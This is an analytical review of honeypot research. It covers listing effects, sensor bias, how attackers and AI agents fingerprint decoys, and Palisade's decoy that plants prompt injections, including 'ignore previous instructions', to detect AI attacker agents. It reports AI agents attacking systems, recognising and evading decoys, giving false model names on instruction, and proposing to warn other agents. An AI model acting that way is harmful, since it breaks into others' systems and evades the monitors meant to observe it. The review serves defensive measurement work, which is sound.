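Eight addresses formed the control group. They had hosted nothing for at least four years, and the team blocked both search engines from reaching them. Another 18 had the same history, but the team let one search engine find one service (SSH, Telnet or a web server) on each. Each of the six pairings of engine and service had three addresses. The remaining seven had hosted a listed web page for at least two years, and the team then blocked both engines from reaching them. The results exclude the search engines' own traffic.

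| Service | Listed on Censys | Listed on Shodan | Previously listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 4.0 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| SSH | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Telnet | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

*Malicious traffic per hour, as a multiple of the control group's.*

Attackers also tried about three times as many different SSH passwords on the listed decoys, often in short bursts. But scanners from three networks probed the unlisted web servers and avoided all those on Censys.

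The effect has the same direction in every row, but the sizes of the multiples are uncertain. Each search-engine figure is based on only three addresses, and the same paper found very large differences between identical neighbours. The paper concludes that people attacking web servers rely more on Censys and people attacking SSH rely more on Shodan. Three addresses per combination are too few to establish that, and for web servers the Shodan multiple is higher than the Censys one.

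The size of the effect also depends on which traffic one counts. A Censys listing multiplied all Telnet traffic by about 73 but malicious Telnet traffic by only 1.6, so counting every connection as an attack would greatly overstate the increase in attacks.

### Previous use of the address

An address's past use can affect the traffic a new decoy receives. The previously listed web servers received 7.3 times as much malicious traffic as the control group, even though neither search engine could reach them during the experiment. Attackers may have used old copies of the listings. But the team had also used those seven addresses to scan the whole internet, which could also have drawn attention to them, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of an old listing.

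Pauley and colleagues found that addresses Amazon added to AWS in 2021 received visits from 21% fewer scanners than addresses it added earlier, even though the newer ones had been in the cloud for at least nine months by then. Some scanners probably use old lists of Amazon's addresses. Traffic meant for earlier tenants also makes the number of visitors vary more between addresses. When the team filtered out sources that were probably looking for an earlier tenant, the standard deviation of visitors per address fell from 27.1 to 14.5, while the average barely changed.

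### Age of the sensor

The rate at which new scanners arrived at a DSCOPE address rose by 67% over its ten-minute life, but by only 34% among sources that ORION also recorded. This suggests that some scanners came because the address had been found to respond. Eleven source addresses consistently made contact later than chance would predict. For ten of them, another address had regularly contacted the same machines first, which implies that one scanner had passed its findings to another.

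To decide how long to keep each address, Pauley and colleagues modelled random arrivals. If d is the time a sensor has been running, the share of its random visitors that have already arrived is

y = 1 − e^(−λd),

where λ is the arrival rate, which they estimated at one per 1,884 seconds. Half of the visitors should then arrive within 22 minutes and 90% within 72. Each rented machine also takes about a minute to start. Dividing y by d + 60 seconds gives the yield for each second of rent, which is highest after 456 seconds, or just under eight minutes. Constantly moving to new addresses is therefore the cheapest way to record many different scanners.

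The 90% figure leaves out attackers who find targets through search engines such as Shodan. According to *SIPHON* (2017), Shodan took one to two weeks on average to list a new device. Listing may be faster now, but an attacker who looks up a ten-minute sensor even a day later will find it gone. The formula covers only attackers who would have come without a listing, and extending it beyond ten minutes assumes that their behaviour doesn't change as the sensor ages. To record attackers who use search engines, an operator needs sensors that stay at one address for weeks, and should expect the count to rise when a listing appears.

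### Apparent value of the target

Most decoys provide no real service, and real systems may attract more determined attackers. The most direct comparison comes from Ethereum, a public blockchain run by thousands of computers, called nodes, that exchange data with one another. In *Initial Evidence of Elevated Reconnaissance Attacks Against Nodes in P2P Overlay Networks*, Seidenberger and Maiti (2024) rented ten AWS servers, two in each of five regions. All ten ran the same collection of honeypots, and one server in each region also ran a real Ethereum node. Over two months the honeypots logged 130.9 million attacks, counting every interaction as an attack.

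The servers with nodes received more attacks. Seidenberger and Maiti fitted a statistical model to the logarithm of the attack counts, allowing for differences between regions, and found that having a node raised the logarithm by 1.111. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, this means about three times as many attacks (e^1.111 ≈ 3.04).

Visitors to the servers with nodes also more often requested files that hold passwords and cloud credentials, and more often probed the ports that Ethereum software uses. Their SSH login attempts concentrated on fewer combinations of username and password. The Gini coefficient of these attempts was 0.43 on the servers with nodes and 0.25 on the others. It is 0 if visitors try every combination equally often and approaches 1 if almost all attempts use the same one.

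This is good evidence that something about a working node attracts attackers, but the size of the effect is less certain than the standard error of 0.008 implies. That figure is small because the model uses 100,000 observations, but they come from only five addresses of each kind. Identical neighbours differed so much in *Cloud Watching* that the chance assignment of addresses could account for part of the gap.

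The comparison also does not show what attracted the attackers. A node announces its address to other nodes, and anyone can collect those addresses. Seidenberger and Maiti found 6,185 active nodes through a public website. Attackers may have come because a node looks like a well-equipped machine that stays online, or just because its address was on a list. The same question remains open in *Towards a First Step to Understand the Cryptocurrency Stealing Attack on Ethereum* (Cheng, Hou and colleagues, 2019), because they registered their decoy on public lists of nodes and also put real money in its account. Separating the two explanations would require a decoy that appears on the lists but runs no node. Under either explanation, an AI agent that nobody uses or has heard of is more like the servers without nodes, so attacks on it may understate what a well-known agent receives.

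### What a raw total measures

The number of attacks a decoy network records depends on the sensors as well as the attackers. Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a day on the average exposed agent in a cloud and 4 on the average agent in an office network. If half of real agents are in each place, the true average is 7. An operator with ten cloud decoys might report 10 ± 2, and one with a thousand would report 10 ± 0.2, which is more precise but still too high by 3.

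More generally, if n independent sensors of one kind record an average rate, its expected squared error is

(r − R)² + σ² / n,

where r is the long-run average for that kind of sensor, R is the rate for the real systems of interest, and σ² is the variance between sensors. Adding sensors reduces only the second term, which is random error. The first term is bias, and reducing it takes other kinds of sensor, with weights that match where real systems run.

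A network of similar sensors can remain biased even when adding more of them reveals few new source addresses. Kempen and colleagues calculated that 200 of their 336 cloud machines would have recorded about 74% of the source addresses that the full network recorded, and that each extra dollar of rent added fewer new addresses as the network grew. But when *Split Skies* compared Tencent with DigitalOcean, only 597 of the 4,896 scanners detected at Tencent also appeared at DigitalOcean.

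Totals can also include traffic unrelated to attackers. Tencent checked that its customers' machines were running by contacting each one every three seconds, and the researchers could not turn this off. The checks produced 16 million packets, which would have made up 60% of Tencent's total if they had been left in the data.

The length of a study also affects its attack count. In *EtherBee*, Seidenberger and Maiti (2025) report 133.8 million attacks over three months from ten servers, arranged as in their earlier paper, which reported 130.9 million over two. The totals are nearly equal, but the monthly rate is about a third lower. Counting attacks per sensor-day corrects for duration, but not for a listing or a change of address. If Shodan lists a group of decoys halfway through a study, the daily rate can rise sharply even though the number of attackers stays the same.

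## How attackers recognise honeypots

An attacker who recognises a decoy can leave before doing anything worth recording. Attackers can identify decoys by fingerprinting, which means recognising a program from small regularities in its behaviour. By 2004, spammers already had a tool called Honeypot Hunter that tested whether the relay servers they hid behind were decoys, according to *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025).

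### Why imitations differ from real servers

A low-interaction honeypot has to use the same protocol as the server it imitates, and its developers usually take the protocol code from an existing library. Vetterl and Clayton (2018) argue in *Bitter Harvest* that this design can give a decoy away before the visitor logs in. Published standards leave many details of a protocol open, so two programs can both follow the standard and still answer an unusual message differently. Programs also become less alike as their developers revise them. The developers of OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH server, changed a harmless detail of its opening exchange years ago. The developers of the library behind the main SSH decoys, who had never promised to match OpenSSH byte for byte, did not make the same change.

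To find differences between how decoys and real servers reply, Vetterl and Clayton sent the same messages to both in a laboratory. For SSH alone, they tried about 11.3 million different messages on each of 14 programs. They scored the similarity of the replies from 0 to 1, and no decoy matched the server it imitated on every message. For each of three protocols (SSH, Telnet and the web), they then picked the message that produced the most distinctive replies.

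They scanned 3.3 billion addresses, 78% of those in the older but still common IPv4 system, and sent the chosen message to the machines that responded. In January 2018 they found 7,605 honeypots on 6,125 addresses. Of these, 2,779 imitated SSH servers, 1,166 Telnet servers and 3,660 web servers.

For SSH, the test had an equal error rate of 1.83%, meaning that at one setting it missed 1.83% of decoys and wrongly flagged 1.83% of other servers. Nobody has a list of the world's honeypots, so the researchers checked the test against decoys they had identified themselves, using a stricter comparison of the same replies. The error rate therefore doesn't include decoys that both methods missed.

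Developers can patch any one difference between a decoy and a real server, but there are thousands. Vetterl and Clayton instead propose building decoys around the real server's code, and they modified OpenSSH to work with a popular decoy.

### Combining several signs

A real server may share one sign with a decoy by coincidence, so Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis (2021), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, ran a series of checks and labelled a machine a honeypot only if every relevant check agreed. They scanned 2.9 billion addresses three times over six months and found 21,855 decoys across nine popular honeypot programs. They could identify 33.9% of these using only data from Shodan and Censys, without contacting the machines.

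Three programs that Vetterl and Clayton had not tested accounted for about 9,000 of the decoys in the higher total, so it does not mean that the number of decoys had nearly tripled since 2018. Neither study looked for high-interaction honeypots, which lack most of these differences.

Many operators made their decoys easy to recognise. Srinivasa and colleagues found that about 98% of the decoys whose settings they report used the default configuration. Vetterl and Clayton found that operators had not updated 27% of SSH decoys for at least 31 months. About a fifth of the SSH decoys shared a cryptographic key with another decoy, although each machine should have its own.

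Shared software and keys also undermine capture-recapture estimates. An attacker who can recognise one decoy program can avoid every sensor that runs it, and so may not appear in either sample.

An attacker who leaves at the first suspicious sign could miss some real victims. Srinivasa and colleagues found 473 SSH servers that accepted default passwords and resembled honeypots on some checks but not on others. They concluded that these were either badly secured real machines or high-interaction honeypots. Vetterl and Clayton suggest that attackers would accept missing some real victims to be surer of avoiding honeypots.

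### Whether attackers check

Attackers may not test for every decoy they could recognise. The company behind MTPot, a decoy built to catch the Mirai botnet's software, told Vetterl and Clayton that MTPot still works because Mirai does not try to identify honeypots. By contrast, Srinivasa and colleagues cite malware with a built-in list of addresses to avoid, some of which belong to security organisations.

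People were still testing for decoys in 2026. Ullrich (2026), in *More Honeypot Fingerprinting Scans*, describes login attempts on a SANS decoy that were plainly such a test. He doubts that hiding the decoys matters much. Many are on home connections whose addresses change, so an attacker's list of decoys soon goes out of date, and SANS mainly wants to observe internet-wide scans rather than targeted attacks.

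His first reason does not apply to most decoys, if the ones in the 2021 study are typical. Srinivasa and colleagues found that only 2.3% of those had changed address during their scans, so a list of them would have stayed useful for months. His second reason holds for an operator who is counting crude scans, but one who wants to know how skilled attackers are has more to lose.

None of these studies measured what share of real attackers leave because they recognise a decoy. The length of a visit doesn't show this, because a visit can be short for other reasons. A script may have only two commands to run, or the attacker may give up because a tool is missing. Bridges and colleagues describe a three-week field test in which visits other than scans averaged 2.96 commands on Cowrie, a popular SSH and Telnet decoy, and 5.83 on the best of several decoys that used a language model to write responses.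 The longer visits could mean that fewer attackers recognised the decoy, or that more of the attackers' commands appeared to work.

### Decoys with responses written by a language model

A language model lets a decoy answer commands its developers never anticipated, without giving an attacker a real system to take over. Bridges and colleagues point out that the model can write a plausible file or a message reporting success, but it can't reproduce a real machine's timing or carry out the action it reports. In an early test they cite, five graduate students judged only 52% of GPT-3.5's responses convincing.

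*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, using AI agents as the attackers. The decoys imitated the programming interfaces of 16 small web applications, including a forum, a login service and a shopping cart. The researchers gave both the attacker and the decoy a specification of the requests the application accepts. The decoy's model wrote a response to each request, taking earlier requests into account. The researchers also built decoys that answered according to simple rules.

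Each attacker had a specific goal, such as deleting a database table or changing the administrator's password. No attacker could achieve its goal against a decoy, so the team also ran the attackers against real versions of the applications to check that they were competent.

The team tested four attackers. Two used a simple agent the team had written, one running on Gemini 3 Flash and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other two were the coding agents Gemini CLI, also running on Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Code, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team told all four that the target might be a honeypot, and that they should report it and leave if they thought so. Each attacker faced each of five model-written decoys 80 times, or five times per application.

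| Attacker | Requests per visit, model-written decoys | Requests per visit, rule-based decoys | Model-written decoys detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent with Gemini 3 Flash | 70.5 | 12.1 | 22% |
| Simple agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.6 | 19.4 | 11% |
| Gemini CLI | 85.3 | 51.4 | 49% |
| Claude Code | 95.7 | 39.9 | 15% |
| Average | 78.5 | 30.7 | 24% |

*Averages across the five model-written decoys, calculated from the results of Vero and colleagues.*

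The attackers recognised the rule-based decoys far more often than the model-written ones, at a rate Vero and colleagues call "overwhelming". They also sent about 2.6 times as many requests to the model-written decoys as to the rule-based ones.

Decoys that use a language model can still be easy to detect. Gemini CLI detected 99% of the decoys built with the language-model version of Trapster, an existing honeypot program, and 97% of those built with its rule-based version. Trapster passes only the requested path to its model, so the model has little information about the attacker's request. In the main tests, attackers most often cited inconsistencies with the specification or with earlier responses. They also complained of slow replies, and the median delay ranged from 3.3 to 13.7 seconds depending on the decoy's model.

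Attackers sometimes made longer visits and still recognised the decoys more often. When the team instructed the decoys to insist that the application was secure, the average visit rose from 78.5 requests to 101.9, which revealed more about the attackers, but detection also rose from 24% to 45%.

Cost was less of an obstacle than one might expect. A typical visit often cost less than a dollar, and attackers spent on average 3.5 times what the decoys cost to run. That average includes a decoy using GPT 5.4 Nano, a very cheap model, where the ratio was 8.9. At the other extreme, a decoy using Claude Haiku 4.5 cost more than three times as much to run as the simple Gemini 3 Flash agent attacking it.

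Costs on the open internet would also depend on how much traffic the model answers. In the field test that Bridges and colleagues describe, requests normally arrived faster than the model provider's limits allowed, so the decoy needed a filter to keep scanning scripts away from the model. A rule-based decoy can answer such scripts almost for free.

An operator can't assume that 24% of real attackers would recognise a model-written decoy, because the experiment tested only four AI attackers on small web applications. It didn't include human experts or mass scans, and all four AI attackers knew that decoys were possible. AI attackers alerted to that possibility identify decoys far more often. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which specific clues raised one agent's detection rate from 19% to 97%.

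### How recognition distorts frequency

Suppose N attackers reach a decoy, a share d of them recognise it and leave, and the rest complete their attacks. The number of completed attacks in the log is then

C = (1 − d) · N, which gives N = C / (1 − d).

Estimating how many attackers came requires knowing d, the share who recognise the decoy and leave. If the log shows 60 completed attacks, the estimate is about 79 attackers when d is 24%, 600 when d is 90%, and 1,200 when d is 95%. When most attackers recognise the decoy, even a small error in d makes the estimate too inaccurate to use.

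Counting connections instead of completed attacks would include attackers who left early, but it would also include harmless scanners and still miss attackers who stayed away because the decoy was on a list. If a share a of attackers stay away for this reason, and N now includes them, the log contains (1 − a)(1 − d) · N completed attacks. Early departures may leave traces that help to estimate d, but the decoy collects no data for estimating a, because those attackers never connect. Even early departures can be hard to identify. The messages that Vetterl and Clayton used left no meaningful entries in the logs of any decoy they tested, and ordinary network faults also break connections.

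Attackers sometimes mistake real systems for honeypots, which complicates the correction. In one set of tests, Gemini CLI reported 26% of the real applications as honeypots. If attackers like it leave 49% of decoys and 26% of real systems, a decoy records 0.51 / 0.74, or about 69%, of the completed attacks that a comparable real system would receive. Dividing the decoy's count of completed attacks by 0.51 would correctly estimate how many attackers reached it, but would overstate how many would complete an attack on a real system.

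### How recognition distorts skill

If skilled attackers recognise a decoy and leave more often than others, those who remain in the log are less skilled on average than the full population. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attackers are skilled, and 80% of the skilled ones and 10% of the others recognise the decoy and leave. The log then contains 20 skilled attackers and 810 others, so skilled attackers make up 2.4% of the recorded population instead of 10%. The log undercounts attackers by 17% overall and skilled attackers by 80%.

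In general, if s is the real share of skilled attackers, and d₁ and d₂ are the shares of skilled and other attackers who leave, the recorded share is

s(1 − d₁) / [s(1 − d₁) + (1 − s)(1 − d₂)].

The recorded share is correct only if d₁ and d₂ are equal. Even attackers who stay may hide their skill. Bridges and colleagues note a common belief that attackers try familiar, low-effort methods before risking a valuable new one, in case the target is a decoy.

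Skill at breaking into applications and skill at recognising decoys may be largely separate. In the Honeyval tests, Claude Code broke into 99% of the vulnerable real applications and detected 15% of the model-written decoys, while Gemini CLI broke into 89% and detected 49%. Skilled attackers may plausibly still be better at recognising decoys, but there is little evidence that they are.

Attackers also need little skill to recognise a honeypot once someone else has automated the process. A beginner can use a shared list or a ready-made tool, and Shodan has offered a public score for how likely a machine is to be a honeypot. If beginners relied on such tools more than experts did, the bias would reverse and the log would make attackers seem more skilled than they are. For now, the tools still miss honeypots. Srinivasa and colleagues found that Shodan's score was zero for many of the decoys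 they had identified.

### How recognition distorts trends

A constant rate of recognition does not distort relative changes over time. But when d changes between two periods, the recorded counts change by

C₂ / C₁ = (N₂ / N₁) · (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁).

Suppose the number of attackers rises from 1,000 to 1,200 while the share who recognise the decoy rises from 10% to 40%, perhaps because a popular attack tool has added a test for it. Completed attacks in the log then fall by 20%, from 900 to 720, even though there are 20% more attackers. If an operator instead updates a decoy and fewer visitors recognise it, the count rises even if the number of attackers has not changed.

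Moving some decoys to new addresses could help explain a fall in recorded attacks. If attackers are avoiding addresses on an old list of known decoys, the count should recover at the new addresses, but if they recognise the software, it should stay low. The test is imperfect because a new address attracts different visitors anyway. A cleaner method would be to run pairs of decoys that differ only in how easy they are to recognise. A real fall in attacks should lower the count at both, but if more attackers have learned to recognise decoys, the count should fall mainly at the more recognisable one.

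## Finding AI agents among the attackers of an SSH honeypot

Decoy operators can also fingerprint their attackers. Most visitors to a decoy login server are scripts that guess passwords, and a few are people. Now that language models can operate a command line, some visitors may be AI agents, and an operator who wants to count them has to distinguish them from the other visitors in the log. Reworr and Volkov (2025) built a decoy for this purpose at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and describe it in *LLM Agent Honeypot*.

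### Text that only a language model would obey

An SSH server, which accepts remote logins, may display a short message called a banner when a visitor connects. After logging in, the visitor gets a shell, where they can type commands and read the output. Palisade modified Cowrie, a honeypot that by default imitates a shell and a file system.

Reworr and Volkov planted instructions in the banner, in the output of common commands and in some of the files. These might be to run an extra command or answer a simple question. A script that runs a fixed list of commands won't respond to them, but an agent passes the text to its model, which may follow them. Prompt injection is usually an attack, but here the defender uses it on the attacker's agent. If the visitor complies, the decoy then prompts it to reveal its original instructions, which could show what its operator wanted.

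People can also read and obey the text, so a second test measures how quickly the visitor responds. The researchers assume that a model answers within a second or two and that a person takes longer. They call a visitor a "potential" AI agent if it acts on the planted text, and "confirmed" if it also responds quickly enough.

Only the planted text is meant to rule out scripts, since the response time is meant to rule out people. A script that somehow passed the first test would almost certainly pass the second as well, because scripts respond quickly.

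### The trials behind the time limit

Before deploying the decoy, Reworr and Volkov attacked it with their own agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The familiar wording "ignore previous instructions" worked 82% of the time on one of two agent designs and 6% on the other. Text posing as an important message from the agent's own user worked every time on both. It extracted the agent's instructions only 40% of the time, so the decoy's first request is for something simpler. The paper doesn't say how many trials these percentages are based on.

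The researchers also timed 173 responses from their agents, 76 of them to planted text. The mean was 1.20 seconds and the median 1.06. The agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, so the researchers used that as the limit. The mean of 13,638 response times from bots that attacked the public decoy was 0.67 seconds. The researchers report only that human testers needed several seconds, so it is unclear how often a person would respond within the limit. Someone pasting prepared commands could be fast for most of a session and slow only when reading the planted text.

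Reworr and Volkov describe two real sessions in detail. In the faster one, the median response time was 1.72 seconds, right at the limit. Only one of the 37 responses was to planted text, and the attempt to extract the visitor's instructions failed. This is weak evidence either way, because extraction also failed 60% of the time on known agents. In the slower session, the median of 266 response times was 4.27 seconds, and many exceeded ten seconds. The researchers suspect that this visitor was a person who happened to comply.

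The slower visitor could also have been an agent running on a slower model. In an attack log published by Pasquini and colleagues, the model Kimi-K3 mostly took four to nine seconds between requests. It was writing short paragraphs, which takes longer than writing a shell command, but a time limit based on GPT-4o would have left it unconfirmed as an agent. An attacker could also add delays on purpose, but would then attack fewer machines per hour.

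### Detections from 2024 to 2026

Palisade put the decoy on ten addresses in various countries and had Shodan and Censys list them. It also gave the addresses sensitive-sounding domain names, including one that suggested a government defence site. The first version of the paper, from October 2024, reported about 800,000 attempts and six potential agents. The revised version, from January 2025, reported 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents over about three months.

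Later figures come from the public dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*. Dropzone AI, a security company, quoted the dashboard in mid-2025. In December 2025, it showed 16,629,593 attempts. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting AI attackers, give a total of over 21 million as of early 2026.

| Date | Attempts so far | Potential agents so far | New potential agents per million new attempts |
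|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | about 800,000 | 6 | 7.5 |
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | 0.27 |
| Mid-2025 | 12.4 million | 9 | 0.23 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Early 2026 | over 21 million | 14 | 0 |

*The last column is calculated from the other two.*

The number of confirmed agents was three in mid-2025 and still three in early 2026.

### How precise is "one in a million"?

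Eight potential agents in 8.13 million attempts is about one per million. This rate is uncertain mostly because eight is a small count. If detections are independent and happen at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of eight gives a 95% interval of about 3.5 to 15.8 for the average count. If the average were 3.5, a count of eight or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 15.8, a count of eight or fewer would be equally rare. Dividing the interval by 8.13 million gives 0.4 to 1.9 potential agents per million attempts. For the three confirmed agents, the interval for the average count is 0.6 to 8.8, so the highest plausible average is about 14 times the lowest.

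Even these intervals are too narrow, because the detections were neither independent nor evenly spread. At a constant rate, 14 detections in 21 million attempts would average about 0.5 in the first 800,000. Six or more would occur there only about once in 50,000 repetitions, so a constant rate describes the data poorly. Perhaps the researchers changed their criteria, or password-guessing traffic grew after the search engines listed the decoys but the number of agents did not grow.

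Some of the detections are also repeat visits. In December 2025, the dashboard showed all 14 coming from seven addresses. The three confirmed agents each appeared once, from different addresses. The other 11 detections came from four addresses, two of them close together, and none passed the response-time test. These 11 could be from one or two curious people who kept coming back, or from a slow agent that someone ran several times.

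The lack of new detections in early 2026 is weak evidence that agents became rarer, because how surprising it is depends on whether attempts or addresses are counted. At the earlier rate per attempt, the roughly 4.4 million new attempts would have produced 3.7 detections on average, and a Poisson count with that average is zero only 2.5% of the time. Based on the rate per address, the expected number is 1.8, and zero would occur 16% of the time.

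### Attempts are not attackers

One script can make thousands of login attempts, each of which may be a single wrong password. Uphill Security's *Harvesting SSH Credentials* (2026) reports 1,531,053 login attempts at 15 SSH decoys in July 2026, from 6,790 IP addresses. The average was 225 attempts per address overall, 712 for addresses in Europe and 111 for those in Asia. At Palisade's decoy, the busiest address made 156,368 attempts.

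If Palisade's visitors also averaged 225 attempts per address, its 16.6 million attempts came from about 74,000 addresses. The seven that triggered a detection would then be about one in 10,500 addresses, instead of one in 1.2 million attempts. The comparison is rough, because Palisade's decoy ran for longer and the two projects may not count attempts in the same way. But counting addresses instead of attempts can change the apparent share of agents by a factor of about 100.

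An attacker may also use both kinds of tool, guessing passwords with a script and starting an agent only after a login succeeds. His campaign could leave 50,000 failed attempts and one agent session in the log. Agents would then look extremely rare as a share of attempts, even though this attacker uses one on every machine he enters. That share would also fall if other people's botnets made more guesses, even if the number of agents stayed the same.

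Reworr and Volkov don't report the number of sessions in which a visitor logged in and received the planted text, which would be the most useful denominator.

### False detections among rare visitors

When agents are rare, even a very accurate test can produce mostly false detections. Let T be the number of visits and A the number of visits by agents. Let s be the share of agents that the test detects, and f the share of other visitors that it wrongly flags. The expected number of detections is

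D = s·A + f·(T − A).

Suppose agents make 10 of 8.13 million visits, and a test detects 80% of those but also wrongly flags one in a million of the other visits. The test would correctly flag eight visits and wrongly flag about eight more, so about half of the visits it attributed to agents would not be from agents, even with such a low false-alarm rate.

Solving for the number of agents gives approximately

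A ≈ (D − f·T) / s.

The test flagged eight visitors as AI agents. If it catches every agent and has no false alarms, the estimated number of agents is eight. If it catches only a quarter of agents, still with no false alarms, the estimate rises to 32. If it catches every agent but wrongly flags one in two million other visitors, the estimate falls to about four.

The false-alarm rate is hard to measure at this scale. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in ten million, researchers would need about 30 million visits by known scripts and people without a single false detection. But they can read 14 transcripts by hand, and they should learn more about those sessions that way than from an average error rate.

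A transcript can still be ambiguous. A person might follow the planted instruction out of curiosity, or paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer. A script that copies words from the server's output into its next command might also appear to obey, especially if the planted text contains the expected answer. A question that the visitor has to work out is a better test, although a person can still answer it.

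### Agents that the decoy misses

If all the detections are real, the count is a lower bound on the number of agents that reached the decoy. An agent that ignores the planted text ends up in the log among the scripts. Others may recognise Cowrie and leave before they see much of the text. *Rouxii* (2026) gives examples of models recognising Cowrie. One noticed that a decoy accepted made-up usernames, and another that the "find" command rejected a standard option. Palisade changed Cowrie's default users and outputs, which may have removed some of these signs.

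Agents' responses to planted text have also changed since the GPT-4o trials. Pasquini and colleagues placed the same style of fake user message on a decoy MCP server, asking visitors to report their model and software to a particular address. Five models from 2026 attacked the decoy 30 times. They sent 27 reports, some empty, and never gave their true names. Any report would reveal an agent's presence, so planted text may still work for counting agents even though it failed to identify them.

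But in all 21 attacks where the researchers could check whether the agent recognised the trick, it called the text a prompt injection. In 12 of them, it also called the machine a honeypot or trap. The agents kept attacking but reported the trick to their operators. One recommended flagging the decoy for other agents, so detecting one agent could lead to fewer detections later.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude from Palisade's numbers that autonomous hacking agents exist but are not yet a significant force. The decoy's data are too narrow to show that agents are not yet significant. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that the data cover a small part of the internet and mostly opportunistic scanning. Their report also describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which agents did 80–90% of the work of attacking about 30 organisations. An agent with a list of chosen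 targets has little reason to log in to an unrelated SSH server. The decoy also isn't designed to detect people who use a model only for advice or to write their tools.

### Identifying the model and its software

Pasquini and colleagues, including Reworr, try to identify the attacking model and its harness, the software it runs in. Knowing both would let an operator group attacks by tool and follow changes over time. Their decoys use only the requests they receive, while some other decoys run code on the attacker's machine.

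They require the attacker to reveal information to get something it wants, instead of planting an instruction. Their decoy MCP server offers passwords and keys for electricity substations. To open a session, the visitor must name the model it uses, in a field that looks like part of the protocol. To get the keys, it must also write several short texts, such as an entry for an operator's log and a note on how to undo the change.

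Agents often give a false model name. In tests of three such decoys, 32% of attacks included at least one false name, usually that of a retired model, and 13 of the 15 models tested gave the name of the same old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once. The researchers therefore keep a list of common false names and accept the first plausible name that isn't on it. This rule identified the model in 89% of attacks, compared with 76% for taking the first name given.

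If there is no usable name, they turn to writing style. A program counts sequences of two to five characters in the visitor's texts and gives more weight to unusual ones. The average over all the texts is a fingerprint f. Each known model m has a template Tₘ, which is the average fingerprint from its earlier attacks. The program picks the model with the highest value of

cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ),

where μ is the average of the stored fingerprints. The cosine is 1 when the two fingerprints differ from the average in exactly the same way.

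The main tests used 15 models in three general-purpose harnesses. Claude Opus 5 also ran in Claude Code. Each pairing of model and harness attacked each decoy six times. For each attack, the researchers randomly chose one of seven tasks, such as stealing credentials or getting in unnoticed, and one of five wordings. Two decoys used MCP and SSH, and the third used A2A, a protocol through which agents exchange messages.

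| Decoy | Declared name only | Writing style only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| A2A | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| SSH | 84% | not tested | not tested |

*Share of attacks in which Pasquini and colleagues identified the right model out of 15.*

Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so writing style is informative, but most of the accuracy comes from declared names. Accuracy from style alone fell to 36% on the MCP decoy when the program had no earlier examples of a task. Accuracy from style and names combined stayed at 90% or above for unfamiliar tasks and harnesses on both decoys.

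A fourth decoy is used to identify the harness. It leaks three credentials in formats that some harnesses partly hide before the model reads them. If the agent sends back a shortened credential, the way it was shortened points to a particular harness. The decoy also holds one request open for 150 seconds to see when the harness gives up, and checks whether the harness sends several requests at once or one after another. The researchers wrote their rules before the test, based on the harnesses' default settings, and identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of attacks. One of the four, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so some of the success in identifying it could come from the model's behavior.

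An attacker can defeat the name test by telling the agent to lie. When the researchers instructed six models to give a specific false name, the models complied in 92% of attacks. Accuracy based on declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while accuracy based on writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. The researchers propose trusting a declared name only if they have a template for that model, which raised combined accuracy under lying from 8% to 79%. But they tested only false names of models without templates, and an attacker who used the name of a model with a template would still get past this rule.

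Even at 90% accuracy, identification can be unreliable for rare models. Suppose one of 15 models makes 1% of attacks, and each model's attacks are misidentified 10% of the time, with the errors spread evenly across the other 14. The rare model would then appear to make 1.6% of attacks, and 44% of the attacks attributed to it would come from other models. Pasquini and colleagues also cite Trace, a system that identifies the attacking model's family from shell commands. It was right in 98% of sessions, but it was tested on only seven models, one per family, in a single scenario.

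All the attackers in the decoy tests were AI agents, so the results don't show how well these methods separate agents from people and scripts. A simple script is unlikely to write a convincing log entry, but a person could. The style test would then assign that person's text to whichever known model it most resembled.

A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attacks, including one that the decoy attributed to DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness. Neither the model nor the harness was included in the tests, so the agent probably declared the model's name itself. Pasquini and colleagues describe such findings as sparse and give no totals for agents or other visitors, so no rate can be calculated.

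## Decoy model servers and what their visitors want

Palisade's decoy imitated an ordinary login server. To see what people do to AI software itself, researchers and security companies have built decoys that imitate the servers language models run on. Most visitors to these decoys check which models are available and leave. Few attempt prompt injection, though the share depends heavily on what one counts.

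### What an exposed model server offers a stranger

A model server is a program that loads a language model and answers prompts sent over a network. Ollama and vLLM are common examples. LiteLLM is a gateway, which forwards prompts to models run by other companies and stores the API keys used to access and pay for them.

Ollama has no built-in authentication, so anyone who can reach it can use it. By default it accepts connections only from its own machine. But its official Docker image (a ready-made package for installing it) accepts them from anywhere, and tutorials routinely tell users to change the default, as *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. LiteLLM accepts outside connections by default, and Zenity Labs notes that it accepts any key if its owner hasn't set a master key.

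Xu and colleagues scanned the internet for open Ollama servers almost every day for a year, ending in February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses in total but only 16,059 on the last day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. Decoys usually stay up for weeks, so they may collect visitors who would not have found a typical real server in time. But real servers may stay open longer than the address counts suggest, because some probably moved to a new address.

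A stranger who finds an open Ollama server can list its models, send them prompts, download new models onto it, and delete or replace existing ones. A stranger who finds an open gateway can run up the owner's bills with several model providers at once, and may also be able to steal the gateway's keys. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes almost 3,000 attempts to trick decoy LiteLLM gateways into sending their master key and provider keys to a server the attacker controlled.

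### How LLMjacking makes money

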